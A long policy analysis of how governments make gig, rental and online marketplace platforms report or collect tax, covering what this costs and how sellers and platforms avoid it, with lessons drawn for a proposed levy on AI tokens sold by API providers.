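*The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2021* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful study for judging platform reports. In 2017 some large platforms stopped sending Form 1099-K to American gig workers below the federal threshold, but Massachusetts began requiring a state version for payments of $600 or more. Workers in neighbouring states mostly stopped getting forms, while those in Massachusetts kept getting them. The study compares how tax returns changed between 2014 and 2018 on each side of the Massachusetts border, among people who lived within 15 miles of it in 2016 and whose federal forms that year showed less than $20,000.

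Workers on the Massachusetts side were about 20 percentage points more likely to receive a form. For each extra dollar that a platform reported, workers declared 28 cents more in receipts and 17 cents more in profit. The two sides had moved in parallel until 2017, and the new law did not affect declared wages, which it had no reason to change. Both facts make it more likely that the forms caused the difference.

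Many experienced workers in the neighbouring states probably went on declaring their income without a form, so a form could not have increased what they declared. The 28 cents therefore does not mean that workers hid the other 72. The study does not show how people new to gig work would respond, and they may be the ones who most need a reminder that they owe tax.

There is also little sign of invented costs in Massachusetts. Claimed expenses offset about 11 of the extra 28 cents in receipts, or 39 percent, which is about normal for platform workers, who typically claim 40 to 60 percent of receipts. About 61 percent of the added revenue became taxable profit, compared with 4 percent in Ecuador. A driver's main costs are a car and fuel, and it is easier for an official to judge whether those claims are plausible than to judge a company's accounts.

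These results favour a levy on the whole price of tokens over a tax on AI companies' profits, at least where the authority relies on reports. If a cloud provider reports a company's sales, the company can still reduce a profit tax by claiming higher costs, but a levy on gross sales allows no deductions. The levy proposed by Irwin and colleagues falls between the two, because a company that can no longer hide its sales could still claim that more of them were for exempt business use.

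### The argument over the threshold

The American threshold mattered little at first, because most major gig platforms sent forms to all their workers, however little they earned. When some of them stopped in 2017, many workers disappeared from the federal data. Garin and colleagues estimate that 770,000 people, nearly a third of all platform workers, were missing in 2018. To get this figure, they assumed that platform work grew nationally at the same rate as in Massachusetts and Vermont, where the threshold was $600. The same method came close to the actual national figures for the years before 2017.

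Which workers were missing from the federal data depended partly on how their pay was legally classified. Ride-hailing apps reported fares as payments they had processed for the driver. Delivery apps usually reported their payments as contractor pay, on a different form with a $600 threshold. Someone who earned $10,000 delivering meals would therefore appear in the data, while someone who earned the same driving passengers might not.

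Congress tried to close the gap in 2021, when the American Rescue Plan Act cut the threshold for Form 1099-K to $600, with no minimum number of transactions, starting in 2022. The IRS postponed the change in December 2022 and again in November 2023. By then it expected the lower threshold to produce about 44 million forms, many of them for people who were not expecting one and might owe nothing. In November 2024 it announced a gradual reduction, to $5,000 for 2024, $2,500 for 2025 and $600 after that. In July 2025 Congress retroactively restored the original threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, so the federal $600 threshold never took effect. Some states still have lower thresholds.

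The Massachusetts results suggest that a low threshold raises the income that gig workers declare. But it also makes platforms report a family that sells its old furniture for less than it paid and owes no tax. Lawmakers could address this by setting a low threshold for work and a higher one for goods. DAC7 has a minimum for goods only, but it is so low that Europe has a similar problem.

Under DAC7, someone who makes 30 sales at €1 each is reportable. According to the impact assessment for the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026), about 13.5 million of the 71 million people who sell through platforms are reported. Large platforms told the Commission that almost 80 percent of the goods sellers they reported had made at least 30 sales but earned less than €2,000. Member states generally do not tax occasional sales of personal belongings,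 so most of these reports were probably of little use. Of the 19 member states that gave a view, 16 thought the threshold was disproportionate.

The proposal would drop the 30-sale test and raise the money threshold for goods to €3,000. The Commission estimates that this would remove about 11.3 million sellers from the reports and leave about 2.2 million. These numbers are rough. The 13.5 million total is an extrapolation from a Swedish survey, not a count of reports. The 80 percent comes from platforms, which would save money by reporting fewer people, and the Commission applied it to all sellers because it could not separate those who sell goods from hosts and service providers. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, complained that a draft's key assumptions were unclear. But the case for dropping the 30-sale test does not depend on the exact total.

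The change is not yet law. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), it needs the unanimous agreement of the member states, and the target date for the new reporting rules is January 2028.

A test based on the number of transactions would work even worse for AI, because a program can send thousands of requests to a model in an afternoon for a few dollars. A threshold in money or tokens would avoid filling the reports with hobbyists.

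### Getting hold of the data

A platform may hold the records that a government needs and refuse to hand them over. Many of Airbnb's voluntary agreements with American cities and states, for example, let it remit lodging tax as a single sum without naming the hosts. Under a common clause, Airbnb did not have to produce anything that identified a host or guest unless the tax agency had first completed an audit of Airbnb and then served a binding legal demand. Dan Bucks, a former director of revenue in Montana, criticised these terms in a 2017 report that the hotel industry's trade association commissioned.

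The hotels were not neutral, but the criticism seems fair. A city with such an agreement gets its lodging tax but can't use the payments to check whether hosts declare their rental income or have the permits they need. It also can't easily test whether Airbnb has remitted everything, because it can't pick a few hosts and compare their bookings with Airbnb's total. Airbnb could promise hosts that the agreement would not expose them, which probably made agreements easier to reach.

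In 2018, New York City passed an ordinance that required home-sharing platforms to send it monthly records of their bookings, including hosts' names and addresses. The city mainly wanted to find illegal short-term rentals, not unpaid tax. Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway sued, and in January 2019 a federal judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect.

The judge held that a platform's customer records are its own private papers under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The city wanted all of them every month, without suspecting any particular host. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the platforms were likely to win. The city settled with Airbnb in 2020 and narrowed the ordinance, for instance by excluding homes rented for only a few nights a quarter. Form 1099-K requires only totals per person, not a record of every booking. A demand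 for cloud providers' complete customer records could face the same constitutional objection.

European courts have been more receptive. A Brussels law required booking platforms to give the tax authority, on request, the details of hosts and the number of nights they had let. Airbnb argued that this broke EU rules protecting online services. In April 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that the duty was a tax measure, which those rules do not cover, and that it applied to all platforms wherever they were based.

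An Italian law went further by requiring platforms to report rental contracts and, if they handled the rent, to withhold 21 percent of it as tax. In December 2022 the Court accepted both duties. It rejected a third, which required platforms without an establishment in Italy to appoint a tax representative there. The Court found that burden out of proportion to its purpose. On this reasoning, an EU country could probably make a foreign API provider report or collect tax, but might have trouble forcing it to appoint a local representative.

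The Airbnb judgments were mostly about free trade in services and did not settle how much personal data an authority may demand. The Court addressed that question in February 2022, in a case where the Latvian tax authority wanted continuing access to details of everyone who advertised a car on a classified advertisements website. The Court ruled that data protection law applies to such requests, so an authority can ask only for what it needs and only for as long as it needs it. A law that lists the required items in advance, as DAC7 does, is easier to defend than an open-ended request.

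### Whether anyone uses the reports

Nobody has yet published a proper measurement of how much tax DAC7 brings in. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) covers 2018 to 2023 and discusses DAC7 only in general terms because the first exchanges came later. Its findings on older reports give some idea of what to expect from DAC7.

Tax authorities use the information they exchange on wages, pensions and bank accounts to check returns, reassess what people owe and pre-fill some tax returns. The evaluation describes this use as "widespread (while not systematic)" and estimates that the exchanges produce tax benefits of around €1.2 billion a year. It also says that member states do not effectively monitor or publish the results. The results are hard to measure partly because an official who reopens a case has usually combined the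 foreign report with domestic records and can't say which of them led to the extra tax. But without knowing what the reports are worth, a government can't easily decide whether to keep requiring them.

Some reporting has been mostly noise. Since 2020, DAC6, another part of the directive, has required tax advisers and other intermediaries to report cross-border arrangements that might be aggressive tax planning. They must decide for themselves whether an arrangement fits one of several descriptions, some of them vague. One covers any arrangement with largely standardised documents, and another covers arrangements with certain confidentiality clauses. By 2025 the authorities had received more than 79,000 reports, about two thirds from intermediaries and the rest directly from taxpayers. Four member states that account for three quarters of all reports told the Commission that the vaguest category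 added little and took a lot of work to process. Many advisers seem to have reported ordinary arrangements as a precaution.

Under DAC7, a platform can take a seller's earnings from its accounts without deciding whether the seller has done anything wrong. An API provider required to report its large customers' spending could do the same. A duty to report "suspicious" use would be closer to DAC6, because the provider would have to interpret what customers were doing and would have a strong incentive to report too much if it faced a penalty for reporting too little.

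### What a useful report needs

An authority can act on a report only if it can tell whom the report is about. EU countries try to link each foreign report automatically to a person or company in their own tax records, mainly by tax number. The success rates for 2025 vary widely:

| Subject of the report | Matched automatically |
|---|---|
| Multinational companies' accounts by country | 81.5% |
| Platform sellers (DAC7) | 69.7% |
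| Financial accounts | 67.9% |
| Possible aggressive tax planning (DAC6) | 56.8% |
| Wages | 39.3% |
| Cross-border tax rulings | 27.3% |

The European Commission attributes the differences mainly to what data the law requires people to collect. Platforms have to ask each seller for a tax number and verify it. For wages, tax authorities pass on what they have on file, which seldom includes the worker's tax number in another country. Without an automatic match, an official has to search by hand or write to the country that sent the report. Even after such efforts, 5 to 15 percent of the data remained unmatched in the older exchanges that the 2025 evaluation examined.

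Tax authorities can automatically match fewer than three quarters of the reports on platform sellers, partly because platforms can't check the tax numbers properly before they send them. The European Commission's online tool tests only whether a number has the right format, so a seller who enters a neighbour's number would pass. The Commission now proposes a tool that would confirm whether the number belongs to the person named. It would be mandatory for tax authorities and optional for platforms. This seems more valuable than asking platforms for additional details, since an authority can do little with details about someone it can't identify.

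API providers often identify a customer by an email address and a payment card. One company may have dozens of accounts, and a reseller's single account may cover thousands of users. A duty to report AI customers would therefore need a tax or company registration number for each account, and a rule for resellers. Lawmakers face a similar problem with platforms. PwC's *EC proposes a more proportionate approach to administrative cooperation and tax compliance* lists several changes under discussion for platform reporting, including a wider definition of platform operator that would include certain intermediary sellers.

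The authority also needs something to compare the report with. A host who appears in a DAC7 report normally files an income tax return, so officials can investigate any gap between the two. An ordinary AI customer files no return that lists its use of AI, so officials would have nothing to check a report of its tokens against. The report could still help an investigator who already suspected someone, but it would not reveal who was breaking a rule. Under a token levy, each AI company would file a return of its taxable sales. Officials could check that return against a cloud provider's report, provided the cloud provider and the AI company were separate companies.

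Finally, tax authorities have to follow up on the reports. The Commission's first full evaluation of the directive, in 2019, found that the amount of data had grown faster than the authorities' capacity to manage it. Pre-filled returns reduce the work for staff, because the taxpayer has to accept or correct the reported figure before any official gets involved. For a token levy, the authority could enter the cloud provider's figure on the AI company's return in the same way. That would work only if the provider reported tokens or sales, and it normally records machine time.

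## What do these duties cost, and who pays?

A business that collects tax or reports on its users pays once to set up a system and then every year to run it. It may also have to answer auditors, correct mistakes and pay penalties. The government needs staff and computers to handle the money or the data. Sellers turning down business because complying is too much trouble is a less visible cost.

### What American sellers told GAO

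For its 2022 report on sales tax, GAO interviewed 14 businesses that sell across state lines, along with trade groups, advisers and researchers. It chose them to represent a range of views, so the interviews show what kinds of costs arise but not their average size. Many of the businesses collected tax on their own sales, not on behalf of other sellers.

Twelve of the 14 firms used tax software or planned to. The other two sold only through marketplaces, which handled the tax for them. The software finds the right rate for each sale and tracks how much the firm sells in each state. Connecting it to a firm's existing systems can cost more than buying it. One firm with about $20 million in annual receipts paid $8,000 for the software and $43,000 to connect it. Another, with about $42 million in receipts, spent about $200,000 on the connection. Large companies that already collected tax in many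 states generally had no added software expense beyond higher usage fees.

For some sellers, compliance cost more than the tax they collected. One spent $1,500 a month to remit less than $500. Another spent $2.25 for every dollar it collected in 33 states over 39 months. Both sellers had a reason to pick their worst figures, but the figures are plausible because filing a return for $50 takes about as much work as filing one for $50,000.

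Software does not protect a seller from liability. A firm with about $40 million in receipts found that a programming error had made it underpay several states for roughly a year. It had to file at least 350 amended returns, and the error cost it almost $250,000 on top of the tax it owed.

A firm that sells everywhere could also face audits from 45 states and the District of Columbia, and from local governments in some states. To appeal, it may have to travel to the state and hire a lawyer there, so some small firms are reluctant to challenge a bill they disagree with. States also send many letters about late payments or whether a firm should register. Firms told GAO they feared that ignoring these letters could lead to an audit.

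### Why fixed costs favour large intermediaries

Shoppers seem to bear the sales tax, but sellers can't pass on the cost of compliance as easily. The tax is charged on each sale, so a seller can add it to the price. Registering in Ohio costs the same whether a firm sells one lamp there or a thousand, so a firm with few customers in Ohio may stop selling there.

GAO heard of businesses that did this, and of others that capped their sales in a state to stay below its threshold. Some switched to products that were simpler to tax. Others went out of business, partly because of the cost of compliance. GAO did not estimate how much trade was lost this way.

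A marketplace can spread the same fixed costs over thousands of sellers. The average marketplace return in GAO's survey was for $4.9 million in tax. Even if preparing one cost $150,000, a hundred times what the small seller above spent in a month, the marketplace would spend about 3 cents per dollar of tax, compared with more than $3 for the small seller.

In most states, the marketplace is also liable for mistakes unless the seller gave it wrong information. Sellers pay for the service through the marketplace's fees, but many probably still save money. One business told GAO that it had switched to selling only through marketplaces to avoid the cost and risk of using tax software.

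A token levy could have the same effect in AI. A small API provider might sell through a large cloud provider's marketplace instead of building its own tax system. This would make the levy easier to collect but make small AI companies more dependent on firms that often compete with them.

### What reporting costs in Europe

The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the directive on administrative cooperation (DAC) estimates that the directive costs about €646 million a year to run, of which businesses pay about €604 million. These figures cover the directive only up to its DAC6 amendment, so they exclude platform reporting. Most of the cost to business, about €550 million, comes from DAC2, which requires banks and other financial institutions to report their customers' accounts.

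The evaluation estimates the directive's benefits at €6.8 billion a year, more than ten times the cost. But €5.6 billion of this comes from reports that multinational companies file about their own activities in each country. Bank reporting, which more closely resembles platform reporting, accounts for only part of the remaining €1.2 billion. PwC complains in its *Second evaluation of the EU Directive on Administrative Cooperation in Taxation (DAC)* (2025) that the Commission does not explain clearly how it reached these numbers.

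The European Commission's *Tax fraud and evasion* (2020), the impact assessment for DAC7, forecast that platforms would spend €875 million setting up their systems and €105 million a year running them. Across an estimated 2,000 platforms, that averages roughly €440,000 each for setup and €50,000 a year after that.

The forecast started from bank reporting, which had cost about €53 per account to set up and €6 to run. The Commission roughly halved both figures, partly because platforms have fewer checks to make and already handle data for a living. It then multiplied them by the number of sellers:

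- 35 million sellers × €25 = €875 million to set up
- 35 million sellers × €3 = €105 million a year to run

The figure of 35 million is based on a guess that half of the roughly 70 million Europeans who buy online also sell. The number of platforms is also uncertain. According to one commercial database, the rules could affect more than 10,000, which would cut the average cost per platform by at least four fifths. The European Commission's own summary advises readers to use the estimates with caution.

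More recent figures suggest the running costs are much higher. In its 2026 proposal to raise the reporting threshold for goods, the European Commission estimated that DAC7 costs around €452 million a year. Its press release, *Tax simplification package to streamline compliance and enhance competitiveness* (2026), said the higher threshold would save platforms €678 million, more than the supposed total cost.

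The lower figure, €452 million, is €40 for each of the 11.3 million sellers who would no longer appear in the reports, and the higher, €678 million, is €60 for each. Most likely, both are estimates of the saving, based on different assumptions about what it costs to report a seller. The higher figure fits better with the Commission's estimate, as reported by Alvarez & Marsal, that the whole proposal would save businesses €1.3 billion a year.

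If this reading is right, reporting a seller costs 13 to 20 times the €3 a year forecast in 2020. At that rate, reporting all 13.5 million sellers now covered would cost platforms between €540 million and €810 million a year. These figures could easily be too high. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) asked for a better explanation of how the draft assessment derived its administrative costs.

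The European Commission had expected DAC7 to raise at least €2.7 billion a year in extra tax, which might justify spending even €810 million. But the Commission assumed that sellers hid half of their income and that reporting would recover all the tax on it. The American studies of Form 1099-K give little reason to expect so much.

Similar rules took effect in Britain in January 2024, but there is no official estimate of what they cost platforms. HMRC's *Reporting rules for digital platforms* (2023), an impact note from the British tax authority, says platforms may have to change their websites, verify sellers' details, train staff and produce files in a set format. HMRC expects a "significant impact" on platforms and a small one on each of the 2 to 5 million businesses that sell through them.

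### What governments spend

HMRC estimated its own costs at £36.69 million, including the cost of 24 full-time staff. For DAC7, the European Commission expected the EU's 27 tax authorities to spend €189 million on set-up, or €7 million each on average, and €31.5 million a year after that. A third of the yearly amount was for staff to check and use the data. Although the reports have a common format, each country has to build its own computer system to handle them.

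| Duty | Cost to business | Cost to tax authorities |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive up to DAC6 (2025 evaluation) | €604 million a year | €42 million a year |
| Platform reporting, DAC7 (2020 forecast) | €875 million, then €105 million a year | €189 million, then €31.5 million a year |
| British platform reporting (2023 estimate) | No figure | £36.69 million |

Businesses bear most of the cost in both EU estimates, so governments have only a weak incentive to keep it down. Three quarters of the American states that answered GAO's survey called their administration of remote sales tax a success. GAO suspects states may have little reason to cooperate on simpler rules while compliance is rising. Some reformers want states to compensate sellers for collecting the tax. Lawmakers would then see at least part of the cost in their own budgets.

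### What thresholds save and what they give up

Governments usually try to protect small firms by exempting those below a threshold. In September 2022, 22 states and the District of Columbia required a remote seller to collect sales tax once it reached $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions there in a year. California, Texas and New York, with their much larger populations, set the amount at $500,000.

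A threshold based on transactions gives small sellers poor protection. A firm that sells a $5 product reaches a 200-transaction threshold with only $1,000 in sales. At a 6 percent tax rate, the state would gain $60, much less than the firm would probably spend on compliance. Iowa and Maine are among the states that have dropped the transaction test. Firms near a dollar threshold still bear some cost, because they have to track their sales in each state to know when they cross it.

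Governments can also exempt small intermediaries. When the European Commission designed DAC7, it found that exempting platforms with turnover below €100,000 would probably cost little tax revenue, because most sales take place on larger ones. It still advised against exemptions. Small platforms might limit their growth to stay exempt, and sellers who wanted to hide their income could move to them. A platform that outgrew the exemption would also have to ask its existing users for tax numbers, which is harder than asking at sign-up.

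These objections are reasonable, but the Commission's cost estimate made exemptions look less necessary than they were. The Commission assumed that costs rise in proportion to the number of sellers, so a platform with 100 sellers would pay only €2,500 to set up its system. But the reporting software would take nearly as long to write for 100 sellers as for 10,000. The Commission acknowledges in the same assessment that compliance weighs more heavily on small firms. The 2026 proposal might exempt platforms with few transactions, according to PwC, though it does not yet specify how few.

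A token levy could probably exempt small API providers without losing much revenue, since a few companies make most of the sales. The same exemption would be riskier for a safety rule, because even a provider with few customers could serve a dangerous one.

### How differing rules multiply the cost

Between 10,000 and 12,000 local governments in the United States levy their own sales taxes, on top of 45 states and the District of Columbia. States with the same $100,000 threshold apply it differently. Illinois requires a seller to collect tax once sales reach $100,000, and Indiana only once they exceed it. Six states count only taxable sales towards their thresholds, while others include some or all exempt sales. Some states leave out sales made through marketplaces. The period over which sales are counted can be a calendar year, the previous 12 months or the last four tax quarters.

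A seller that crosses the threshold may have to register before its next sale, as in Maine, or by the following January, as in Alabama. The expense comes from checking every rule in 46 places and noticing when one changes, not from understanding any one of them.

Alabama shows how much a state can simplify tax collection. It has more than 300 local tax authorities, but a remote seller can charge a flat 8 percent throughout the state and send all the money to the state government, which divides it up. But a business that opens a shop or warehouse in Alabama generally loses the flat rate and has to deal with the different local rates.

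Partial reforms save sellers less. Colorado has a central filing system, but about a fifth of the 70 localities that run their own sales taxes had not joined by September 2022. Sellers had to register separately with each of those, and every locality could still conduct its own audit.

Twenty-four states have joined the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which requires each member to administer local taxes centrally and use largely the same tax base throughout the state. Some remote sellers in these states get free or cheaper software, and the software company handles notices and audits for them. But no state joined in the four years after *Wayfair*. Common rules reduce local governments' control over what they tax, and Louisiana's voters rejected a single statewide collector in 2021. GAO recommended that Congress consider working with the states to set nationwide limits.

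European Commission estimates give some idea of how much common procedures can save. Multinational groups currently notify tax authorities separately under two parts of the directive. The Commission wants to replace this with a single notification that one company could file for its whole group, and estimates that the duplication costs up to €270 million a year. It also expects its proposed tool for checking tax numbers to save up to €70 million a year in corrections. The tool would cost at most about €27 million to set up and €14 million a year to run.

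Making the platform collect the tax can also simplify administration. A study for the Commission, reproduced in part in VATupdate's *European Commission issued final report VAT in the Digital Age* (2022), examined treating platforms for short stays and passenger transport as if they supplied the service themselves, which would make them owe the value added tax. According to the study, administrative costs would probably be low because many of the actual sellers are individuals or small firms.

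### Costs that an AI mandate would share

An API provider can sell to customers in dozens of countries from its first day. If each country had its own levy, a small provider would have to deal with separate thresholds, returns and auditors, much as an American online shop does. Within the United States, a single federal levy, like the one in the House bill of August 2026, would avoid the problem that separate state levies would create.

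Providers would also have to determine where their customers are. An online shop that ships goods has a delivery address, but an API provider may have only a billing address, and the people using the model may be somewhere else. The customer's country is enough for a national levy, but a state or city levy would require a more precise location. A company with employees in several states might have to divide its token use among those states.

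Exemptions for certain uses could be the most expensive feature. American businesses that buy goods tax-free usually have to give the seller an exemption certificate, and the requirements vary considerably by state. One firm that makes mostly exempt sales told GAO that it spent about half of its time managing certificates. Because most states count exempt sales towards their thresholds, a firm may have to register and file returns in a state where it has no tax to remit.

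The token levy that Irwin and colleagues propose would exempt business use, so a provider that sells mainly to businesses would need proof of exemption for most of its sales. Some customers would use one account for both exempt and taxable purposes. A levy without exemptions would be much cheaper to run, but it would also tax the AI that businesses use to make other products, and businesses would pass some of that cost on to their customers.

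## How have platform mandates been avoided, and which have failed?

Platform mandates have mostly raised revenue, but people have found ways around them. Buyers can shop where nobody collects the tax. Sellers can stay off the platform or lie about where they are. Platforms can rearrange their fees so that the tax applies to less of the price. A few levies on digital services have failed outright, because users avoided the companies collecting them or because the public would not accept the tax.

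### Buyers who shop elsewhere

Before *Wayfair*, some states tried to make online retailers collect sales tax by widening the definition of physical presence to include a retailer's subsidiaries or affiliates (websites that earn a commission for sending it customers). People called these laws the "Amazon tax". Amazon began collecting in 19 states between July 2012 and February 2015, while many of its competitors did not.

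*Can Taxes Shape an Industry?* (Baugh, Ben-David and Park, 2014, revised 2016) used bank and credit card records from 2.7 million households to track spending as Amazon began collecting sales tax in their states. Once it did, households spent 9.4 percent less at Amazon before tax, or about 1.2 percent less for each 1 percent that the tax added to the price. Spending on purchases of at least $250 fell by 29.1 percent. The larger drop makes sense because an 8 percent tax adds $40 to a $500 camera but only 80 cents to a $10 book, and finding another shop takes about as long for either.

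Some of the spending went to competitors. Sales at Newegg, an online electronics retailer, rose by 13 percent, but Newegg is much smaller than Amazon, so this accounts for only a small part of what Amazon lost. Retailers could also avoid the laws by dropping their affiliates in the states concerned. Overstock.com did this, as did Amazon in some states.

*Wayfair* closed most of these gaps, but shoppers near a state border can still avoid sales tax by shopping in a neighbouring state that has none. Washington State extended its sales tax to more online purchases in October 2018, and neighbouring Oregon has no sales tax. *The Effect of Economic Nexus on Sales Tax Avoidance and Retail Purchases* (Fox, Robinson and Stewart, 2024) compared household purchases in the two states and examined vehicle trips to five Oregon shopping centres near the border. After the change, Washington households bought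 more in physical shops relative to Oregon households, especially in counties near the border. Washington residents also made more trips to the Oregon centres.

Only the trips to Oregon are tax avoidance, because a Washington resident who switches from online shopping to a store in Seattle still pays sales tax.

An earlier Washington reform, also aimed at people who avoided tax by buying remotely, seems to have had a similar effect. Harbolt (2019), in *Tax Avoidance through E-Commerce and Cross-Border Shopping*, studied taxable sales across the state from 2005 to 2015 and found that, after the reform, consumers near Oregon and Idaho became more responsive to the difference in tax rates than those in the interior.

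Driving to another state to avoid sales tax takes time and fuel, so only people who live nearby are likely to do it. The revenue gains after *Wayfair* suggest that most buyers did not shop across state lines to avoid the tax. Distance does not limit AI users in this way, because they can reach a foreign API provider about as easily as a domestic one.

### Sellers who pretend to be local

Sellers have more to gain from avoidance than any single buyer, and Britain has a long record of how they do it. In the 2010s, many sellers outside the European Union shipped goods in bulk to British warehouses called fulfilment houses and sold them through marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay. They owed British value added tax (VAT) on every sale, but some never charged it. *Investigation into overseas sellers failing to charge VAT on online sales* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's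 public spending watchdog, cites an estimate by the tax authority, HMRC, that the loss was £1 billion to £1.5 billion in 2015–16. HMRC had not prosecuted anyone. The sellers were abroad, and prosecutors would have had to prove intent to commit fraud.

HMRC's first remedy, introduced in September 2016, let it hold a marketplace liable for a seller's unpaid VAT if the marketplace failed to act after a warning about that seller. HMRC still had to find the offenders itself, and by March 2017 it had issued only 37 full notices. In January 2021 the government made marketplaces liable, without any warning, for the VAT when overseas sellers used them to sell goods already in the country. Marketplaces also became liable for VAT on imported consignments worth up to £135, wherever the seller was based.

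HMRC estimates that the change brings in at least £1.5 billion a year, five times what it had predicted, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling tax evasion in high street and online retail* (2024). It also thinks that evasion has roughly halved. HMRC attributed the unexpected revenue mainly to the growth of online shopping during and after the pandemic, but had not done the calculation to confirm this. By June 2026 the total had passed £8 billion, according to HMRC and HM Treasury's consultation paper *Extending VAT online marketplace liability to combat non-compliance* (2026). That figure includes the effect of ending a VAT exemption for low-value imports, so some of the money comes from taxing more goods rather than from better compliance.

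The 2021 rule also gave overseas sellers a new reason to pretend to be based in Britain. A marketplace collects VAT on goods already in Britain only if the seller is based abroad. A seller based in Britain remits its own VAT, and owes none if its turnover is below £90,000. If an overseas seller passes as British, the marketplace doesn't collect the £20 of VAT on a £120 item, and the seller can keep that money or use it to undercut honest competitors.

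Sellers pose as British using forged documents, shell companies registered in Britain and accounts bought from private individuals. Some hijack the VAT number of a genuine business, usually without its knowledge. Others reduce the tax at the border by undervaluing a shipment or splitting it into consignments below £135, on which no import VAT is due. A seller who did this and also posed as British could avoid VAT both at the border and at the point of sale.

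Some firms sell help with evasion. In one marketing video, apparently from overseas social media, a firm explained that tax authorities had learned to spot companies with only a mailbox address. It offered a real business address with water and electricity bills. It said it could also supply local employees and payslips, even after a review had begun, because the marketplace would allow a month to respond. The National Audit Office reproduced a translated transcript but had not verified the translation.

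Marketplaces are poorly placed to catch this. They must take reasonable steps to determine where a seller is established, but HMRC holds much of the evidence, and taxpayer confidentiality prevents it from showing them its records. In early 2024 HMRC wrote to 12,000 businesses that it believed had no real establishment in Britain. By May, the vast majority had sent no evidence to the contrary. HMRC notified at least one marketplace, but told it that this was not a ruling and that the marketplace, which was liable for getting the answer right, should still form its own view.

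HMRC's own checks were also weak. From September 2022, a large number of overseas businesses changed their registered address to a single flat in Cardiff, whose resident received more than 11,000 letters about unpaid VAT. HMRC's systems did not flag the address at first. The cause was a tax agent's typing error, and HMRC found no evidence of fraud, but its systems might also have missed a deliberate fraud at first.

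The known losses are small compared with the gains. HMRC estimated that overseas online retailers failed to pay about £700 million of VAT for 2021–22, of which only about £150 million may have involved marketplaces. That £150 million is a tenth of what the 2021 rule brings in each year, £1.5 billion. But the estimates are uncertain, and HMRC uses them only for internal planning. It also does not know how many sellers are posing as British undetected.

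The European Union has a related weakness at its borders. A marketplace can charge VAT when it sells an imported item worth up to €150, and the parcel then carries a registration number so that customs officers do not charge the tax again. A dishonest importer can put someone else's valid number on an untaxed parcel, and customs officers cannot tell from the number alone whether the tax has been paid. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, warned in 2025 that simplified import procedures left VAT insufficiently protected against fraud.

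### Extending the mandate to domestic sellers

Making marketplaces collect VAT on every seller's sales would remove the incentive for sellers to pose as British. Amazon proposed this, according to *Extending deemed reseller rules to combat VAT fraud* (2025), an article from ICAEW, a British accountants' professional body. The change would spare Amazon much of the work of deciding where each seller is based and put its honest sellers on a more equal footing with dishonest ones.

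The government took up a version of the idea in its 2026 consultation. It estimated that tens of thousands of British businesses on marketplaces were not meeting their VAT obligations, which could cost hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Some spread their sales over several marketplaces so that each account looks too small to owe VAT. Others charge customers VAT and then dissolve the company before paying it to the government.

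To protect genuinely small firms, the government's lead proposal was that a marketplace should collect VAT only when a British business sold more than £90,000 on that platform. This would miss many of the sellers it was meant to catch. A business with sales of £80,000 on each of three platforms has a turnover of £240,000 and should be charging VAT, but no platform would have to collect it. The consultation acknowledged that sellers could also split their sales between accounts on one platform, and asked about a lower threshold. ICAEW's *Changes proposed to the VAT rules for online marketplaces* (2026) questioned whether the proposals would work and suggested an alternative.

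The government went ahead with a reform in its Budget of October 28, 2026. It presented a crackdown on online sellers as a way to pay for tax breaks for small high street shops (Armstrong and Koopman, 2026, *Healey funds high street tax cuts with raid on gambling firms*). *Online sellers face new VAT burden* (Coates, 2026) describes the change as a shift of tax responsibility to marketplaces that will affect sellers' margins and prices. *The Budget and VAT* (VAT Team, 2026), a tax adviser's guide, counts the marketplace obligations among the most significant VAT measures to prepare for.

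Under the business exemption in Irwin and colleagues' token levy, API providers, like marketplaces, would have to judge exemption claims that only the tax authority could check properly.

### Sellers who stay off the platform

A seller that uses its own website can avoid a marketplace mandate without deceiving anyone. In the United States, it may still have to collect sales tax under a state's economic nexus law, but the state must identify the seller before it can enforce that law.

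The only national estimate of how many such sellers fail to comply is weak. Wilford (2022), in *Nearly 50,000 Remote Businesses Out of Compliance With Wayfair*, combined government counts of retailers without shops with a survey by Avalara, a company that sells tax software. In late 2019, only 29 percent of firms with fewer than 20 employees told Avalara they were fully compliant. Wilford applied the survey's rates to the number of firms of each size and estimated that 48,564 businesses were not compliant.

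Wilford, who works for a taxpayers' advocacy group, says the figure is not meant to be authoritative. It counts a firm that complies in 20 states and misses one as non-compliant, and some of the businesses were too small to owe anything. The survey results are also erratic. Between February and May 2022, the share of small firms that reported full compliance rose from 45 to 74 percent, while the share of large firms fell from 70 to 33 percent. It's hard to think of anything that could have caused such fast changes in opposite directions. The estimate is consistent with GAO's interviews but adds little evidence beyond them.

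### Platforms that change who pays the fee

A platform can legally reduce the tax on a sale by changing how it charges for its services. *Regulatory Incidence and Platform Fee Architecture* (Tremblay and Mummalaneni, 2026) explains how this works under American sales tax laws. A marketplace usually takes a commission from the seller, who includes it in the listed price, and the tax applies to the whole price. If the marketplace instead charges the buyer a separate fee at checkout, the tax generally does not apply to the fee.

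In their example, the sales tax is 10 percent, the listed price is $100 and the platform takes 20 percent of it from the seller. The platform could drop the commission and charge the buyer a fee of 25 percent. The seller can then list the item at $80 and earn as much as before:

| | Seller pays the fee | Buyer pays the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | $100 | $80 |
| Sales tax at 10% | $10 | $8 |
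| Fee added at checkout | None | $20 |
| Total paid by the buyer | $110 | $108 |
| Platform receives | $20 | $20 |
| Seller keeps | $80 | $80 |

The state loses the $2 that the buyer saves. This loss always equals the tax rate multiplied by the fee, here 10 percent of $20. The new fee has to be 25 percent to bring in the same $20, because it applies to a lower price of $80.

Tremblay and Mummalaneni estimate that Amazon could create just over $3 billion a year in value by replacing a 15 percent commission with a 17.65 percent fee on buyers. Buyers would gain about $2.6 billion and Amazon about $480 million. They assume $345 billion in sales by third-party sellers and an average tax of 5 percent. At that rate, the tax on the commission is about $2.6 billion, so nearly all of the buyers' gain is tax that states would no longer receive.

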